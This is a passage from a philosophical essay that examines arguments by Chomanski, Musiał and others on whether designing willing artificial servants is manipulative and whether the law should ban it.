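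The attitude may be avoidable, however. A designer who sincerely believes that service is the happiest possible life has still made the decision for someone else. But suppose some engineers reasonably believe they are building an ordinary appliance, and it turns out to be a person. They did not presume to run anyone's life, because they did not think anyone was there. Sparrow suggests a similar exception for someone who is kind to a robot dog after reasonably mistaking it for a real one. Chomanski's claim is therefore more convincing if limited to designers who know, or ought to suspect, that they are making a person.

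Another philosopher, Sophie Gibert, holds a view that would undermine the argument more thoroughly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she thinks manipulation is never wrong in itself, only when it infringes some other right. If she is correct, Chomanski has to say whose right the designers infringe. The obvious candidate is the servant's right to choose its own life, but relying on it would return him to the dispute he hoped to avoid, about whether the design wrongs the servant. Gibert, however, has to find an infringed right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation. The advertiser with the empty cinema infringed nobody's rights, so readers who still think he did something wrong have a reason to side with Chomanski.

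Patricia Greenspan describes two approaches to manipulation, one based on violated autonomy and the other, closer to virtue ethics, on violated trust. Neither helps Chomanski much, because he has granted that the servant may be autonomous, and the servant cannot have trusted anyone before it existed. He needs a vice that people can show towards someone with whom they have no relationship yet, so his argument depends heavily on Baron's idea of being too ready to steer others.

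### Can good results justify it?

Chomanski concedes that building servants might do more good than harm, but still concludes that it is wrong. Baron thinks manipulativeness is always objectionable but sometimes justifiable, particularly when it prevents significant harm. Musiał adopts the same distinction and infers that showing a practice is manipulative is not enough to show that we should ban it.

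The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an FBI interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. The manipulation might be wrong "pro tanto", meaning that it always counts against what he does, even though the lives he saves count for more. Or it might be wrong only "prima facie", meaning that there is a presumption against it, which disappears in a case like this. If an honest method would work equally well, he has a moral reason to prefer it only if the manipulation is wrong pro tanto. In her 2014 paper, Baron combined the two ideas, holding that some manipulation is not wrong at all and the rest is wrong to a degree that other considerations can outweigh.

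Baron's emphasis on preventing harm helps Chomanski. The benefits he concedes are mostly economic, such as cheaper labour, and going without them would not be a disaster. Suppose instead that an epidemic would kill millions unless engineers built artificial nurses who wanted to nurse above almost everything else. On Baron's view, the engineers could probably justify building them, but should prefer nurses with a freer choice of career if those would save as many people.

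The epidemic also raises a problem for her account, because she defines excess partly by the ends for which someone steers others. If the end is good enough, the steering may not be excessive, and then the engineers are not manipulative. The Mars case is similar. In *The Moral Permissibility of Terraforming*, Schwartz argues that Sparrow and other critics give no good reason to think terraforming is morally prohibited, and that concerns about a planet's beauty no longer apply if humanity faces extinction. People who changed Mars because they had nowhere else to live would look desperate rather than arrogant.

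The nurses' designers can be acting objectionably but with justification only if some means are excessive whatever the end. Chomanski's argument suggests that some are, because he objects to designers closing off other lives the servant could have led and bypassing the servant's reasoning, and the nurses' designers do both. The lives saved could outweigh that objection, but a lower laundry bill probably could not.

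## Does the argument rule out all designed persons, and would it justify a ban?

Chomanski argued in 2021 that a company could create artificial people for profit without acting wrongly, provided it met certain conditions. Nobody may own these people, and they must not want to cause suffering. They must have a broad range of abilities, especially the ability to learn, and be able to criticize their employers and their tasks. They must also be able to change jobs or stop working altogether, and have a life outside work.

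*Prudential reasons for designing entitled chatbots* suggests that companies might never develop robots with rights, because it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully make money from artificial persons without selling them. Chomanski borrows a solution from football. A team that trains a young player receives some money from the player's first employer, although it never owned the player. In the same way, the company that hires an artificial person would pay that person's makers for the training.

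This improves on Petersen's suggestion that a servant might owe the cost of its own manufacture, because the worker does not begin life in debt. The worker may still bear some of the cost, since a company that must pay a fee to hire someone will probably offer lower wages. The makers also earn nothing from a person who never wants a job, so they have a reason to make sure it wants one.

### Workers and random persons

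Musiał objects to this incentive in a paper that appeared online in 2022 and in print in 2024. He agrees with Chomanski that nobody can build a willing servant without being manipulative, but he thinks the makers of Chomanski's workers are manipulative too. They want the fee, so they give each worker a desire to work without consulting its reason. He thinks they are less manipulative than a servant's makers because the desire is weaker and the worker will acquire other desires for itself. He points out that Chomanski said in 2019 that designers can be manipulative without complete control over an AI's psychology.

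Musiał thinks the designers could not avoid the charge by making the desire even weaker, because he doesn't measure excess by strength alone. People can influence each other's desires while respecting each other's reason, and designers could create a person without choosing its desires at all. If designers ignore both possibilities, he considers their influence excessive.

Parents might seem equally manipulative, since they choose to have children and then narrow their options. Musiał replies that parents can explain and persuade. He thinks parents who do this are not manipulative, unlike those who rely on force and orders. Designers cannot reason with the person they are designing, because that person does not exist yet.

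Musiał thinks designers can avoid manipulativeness only by giving a person no initial desires or by letting an algorithm pick the desires at random. The designers must be unable to predict what the algorithm will pick, and the algorithm must not be a person, or it would be manipulative itself. He makes an exception for any desires a being must have to count as a person. He also requires that persons with random desires be able to examine and change their desires about as well as humans can. Such persons would be as hard to control as we are, and people would create them for much the same reasons they have children.

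### The desire to cause suffering

If the designers remove the desire to cause suffering from the algorithm's list, they limit the person's options without consulting its reason, which is manipulative by Musiał's standard. Chomanski's rule that workers must not want to cause suffering is manipulative for the same reason. Musiał accepts this manipulation because he thinks preventing suffering can justify it. He also suggests we could leave the desire on the list and rely on socialisation to keep it in check, as we do with humans.

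It is hard to see why removing the desire to be cruel would need justification. A person without it doesn't seem to have lost anything, whereas the epidemic nurses lose the chance of other lives they might have valued.

Baron's account supports this reaction. Designers who leave cruelty to chance seem to influence the person too little, like a host who lets a drunk guest drive home. Musiał reaches a different conclusion because he treats influence as excessive when the designers could have avoided it. But avoidable influence can be slight and well judged. A mother who sings to her baby in the hope that the child will grow up to love music is not manipulative, even though she could have chosen not to sing.

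The case of the baby also raises a problem for Musiał's defence of parents. Parents form a newborn's tastes and habits before they can reason with it. If this shows disregard for the child's reason, all parents are manipulative at first. If it doesn't, because the child cannot reason yet, designers have the same excuse. Musiał could answer that parents give reasons later, when the child is old enough to question its upbringing, but designers could do that too, by telling a worker why they made it fond of work and helping it change if it disagreed.

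These difficulties count against Musiał's strict standard more than against Chomanski's original argument. Chomanski can hold that removing cruelty is reasonable, whereas giving someone an overwhelming love of laundry is excessive. It is harder to say whether the design of his workers is excessive. A moderate liking for work is useful to anyone who has to pay for their own electricity, and many parents try to instil one, but the workers' makers profit from it. One reasonable test is whether they would have instilled as much interest in work if they had no share in the proceeds. Similarly, Bales suspects that designers can preserve a person's autonomy if they choose goals for the sake of that person's flourishing and leave them substantial freedom to decide how to pursue it.

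### The professor and the kidnapper

In his 2023 article, Chomanski argues that criminal law should generally permit making willing servants, even if doing so is wrong. He starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that the law should punish only harm to others. Because of the non-identity problem, it is hard to show that making a servant harms the servant, so on Mill's principle the law should not punish it. But he thinks the law should permit the practice even if it does harm servants, and even if the law may sometimes punish harmless immorality. He supports this with stories in which one person does something wrong and another responds with force.

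In a case Chomanski calls U1, a professor wants a gifted student to become his intellectual heir. He advises her to go to graduate school in philosophy and leaves out former students who had fulfilling careers in law, business or journalism. She trusts him completely and develops an overwhelming desire to be a philosopher. The professor has more or less dictated her life plan, which is Walker's complaint about the makers of the robot nanny. A man called Clancy hears about it, kidnaps the professor and locks him in a utility closet. Clancy's response is plainly excessive, and Chomanski infers that criminal punishment would be excessive too. He allows that the law might punish some ways of shaping a person's desires, such as raising a child to be an alcoholic.

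In U2, the professor slips a mind-control pill into the student's water. Chomanski accepts that a violent response might seem appropriate, but he thinks the pill is a poor comparison for designing a servant. The pill overrides values and a capacity for reasoning that the student already had, whereas an artificial person has neither until its designers program it.

He therefore offers U3 as a closer comparison. The student is a freshman who doesn't know what career she wants. Over time, the professor instils in her a love of philosophy and a high tolerance for turgid prose, then gives her the same misleading advice. In U4, the professor persuades another talented student to apply only to mediocre graduate programmes, where the student is happy but achieves less than he could have. Chomanski uses this case to address the complaint that servants never fulfil their potential. He thinks the professor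 acts wrongly in U3, and may do so in U4, but should not go to jail in either case.

The professor in U3 works slowly, whereas designers could install a servant's values in an instant. Chomanski argues that speed makes no moral difference because no small increase in speed does. He models this on David Chalmers's argument that a person could survive the gradual replacement of their brain with artificial parts. But small differences can add up. An extra kilometre an hour never seems to make safe driving dangerous, yet enough of them do. Speed also affects whether anyone can object. A student who has absorbed half of the professor's values can still stop and ask what he is doing to her, but instant programming leaves no time for that.

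### The farm and the school

Some legal philosophers think the state may have reason to punish immorality that harms nobody. For Antony Duff, this includes serious denials of another person's moral status. Chomanski responds with the example of the McDonalds, who have a son, Ronald, only so that he will work on their farm. They raise him to be obedient, though they would grudgingly let him leave. In another version, they give him genes that make him likely to obey and to enjoy farm work. Their neighbour Denny kidnaps Ronald so that better parents can raise him. In a variant of the first version, she instead locks the McDonalds in her barn for a year. Chomanski thinks Denny's response is excessive, even if being taken away would be in Ronald's interests.

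Steven Wall argues that criminal law should promote good character. Chomanski replies that servants could have good characters, so making them might increase the total amount of virtue even if their designers are manipulative. He compares the designers to Edna, a miserable and unkind schoolteacher who puts many able pupils off going to college. They stay on their parents' farms, where they tend to be as virtuous as anyone else and fairly satisfied with life. Edna is a bad teacher, but it would be wrong to lock her in a basement for it. The comparison is loose because Edna doesn't mean to discourage her pupils, while the designers choose what their servants will want.

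For readers who consider servility itself a vice, Chomanski imagines a convent where nuns raise abandoned babies to put everyone else's needs before their own. He thinks raising children this way is probably wrong, but recommends nonviolent responses, such as withdrawing public funds from the convent, refusing to deal with it or writing books against it.

### Is punishment like kidnapping?

Clancy's behaviour is objectionable partly for reasons that do not apply to a court. He has no authority over the professor, who had no warning and no trial. If Clancy locked a stockbroker in a closet for lying to clients, that would be outrageous too, but it wouldn't show that fraud should be legal.

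Chomanski anticipates part of this objection. He says Clancy's actions would still look too violent if he were a police chief enforcing the law. That is plausible for career advice, but part of the reason is that we do not want the police to supervise conversations between teachers and students, and we have less reason to object to police inspecting a factory.

Chomanski also considers a milder penalty, in which Clancy forbids the professor to advise students and kidnaps him only if he disobeys. He thinks this is hardly any better, because the ban still depends on a threat of violence. But every enforceable law, even a parking regulation, depends on that threat if someone keeps defying it. A committed libertarian might accept that this counts against parking regulations too, but Chomanski wants his argument to work without assuming any particular theory of what the law should punish.

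The farm story is persuasive largely because we are reluctant to break up families. Bales thinks people have a broad right to have children, because raising them gives many lives meaning, but plausibly have no such right to create AIs. Denny also takes an existing child away from his parents, whereas a ban on making servants would stop a company before there was anyone to take away. The version with engineered genes comes closest to designing a servant. One can condemn Denny in that case and still want a law that stops clinics from selling genes for obedience.

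The stories therefore support the modest conclusion that an act can be wrong without deserving prison. They give much less reason to oppose fines or licensing rules for companies that make servants.

### The right to an open future

Chomanski thinks the case for state intervention is much stronger if designing a servant violates its rights. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which parents violate by closing off important choices before the child is old enough to make them. Chomanski replies that the state should not punish every violation of a right. Children have a right to free expression under a United Nations convention, but we do not expect the state to punish parents who tell a child to shut up and do their homework.

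He also doubts that the right applies to all artificial persons. Feinberg's defence relies on children being born with their own temperaments and potential talents, so that they help to shape themselves from the start. An artificial person may have only the temperament and potential talents its designers gave it.

This second reply has the strange consequence that the more completely designers decide what someone will be like, the less that person can complain that they closed off its future. One of Musiał's random persons might have the right, because its temperament came from chance, while a willing servant would not. The reply also fits badly with the basic drives that Chomanski mentioned in 2019, which would give even a servant the beginnings of its own character.

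Chomanski leaves room for a ban on extreme servility, as in the cases of the talking cow and Robo-Jeeves, but the line is hard to draw. If the law forbids making a butler who would die to spare its owner a 1 percent loss of welfare, it is unclear whether it should also forbid one who would die to prevent a 10 or 50 percent loss. Chomanski suggests a vague law against "grossly inadequate" self-respect, which communities could interpret differently. This respects disagreement, but a manufacturer could build its most servile models wherever the courts were most lenient. Courts already apply vague standards such as "reckless driving", so the lack of a precise threshold is a weak reason to permit everything short of extreme servility.

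### Disregarding a mind that does not exist yet

Chomanski's two papers seem to conflict. In 2019 he objected that designers ignore the servant's ability to respond to reasons. But in 2023 he argues that the servant has no abilities until its designers program it. If so, it is unclear what they are ignoring.

We can reconcile the two claims if people can disregard someone who does not exist yet. An architect who designs a block of flats without ramps disregards future residents who use wheelchairs, even if none of them has been born. Similarly, the designers know that the servant will be able to reason, and they arrange for its reasoning to reach the conclusion they want. They disregard its reason without overriding anything it already has.

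This reconciliation makes the 2023 argument harder to defend. The stairs are an obstacle to a wheelchair user who moves into the building, even though they were there before she was. Likewise, a servant who tries to reconsider its life will meet an obstacle that its designers put there on purpose. In that respect, the designers treat it worse than the professor treats his student in U1, because he leaves her ability to reason intact.

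The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ordinary manipulation from the "global" kind discussed in debates about free will, which might deprive its victim of free will completely. It adds that few people have explored how the two are related. Misleading career advice is ordinary manipulation, whereas choosing all of someone's initial values looks more like the global kind. We may therefore be right to be more lenient with the professor than with the designers.

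Chomanski's argument also assumes the designers finish their work before the servant exists. Bales notes that machine learning might change desires a system already has, which could amount to brainwashing, though he sets the possibility aside. If a system became a person partway through its training, the rest of the training might replace values it already held, as the pill does in U2. A company would do the same if it updated a servant that had begun to lose interest in laundry. Chomanski allows that force might be an appropriate response to the professor with the pill, so his reasoning is compatible with a law against these practices.
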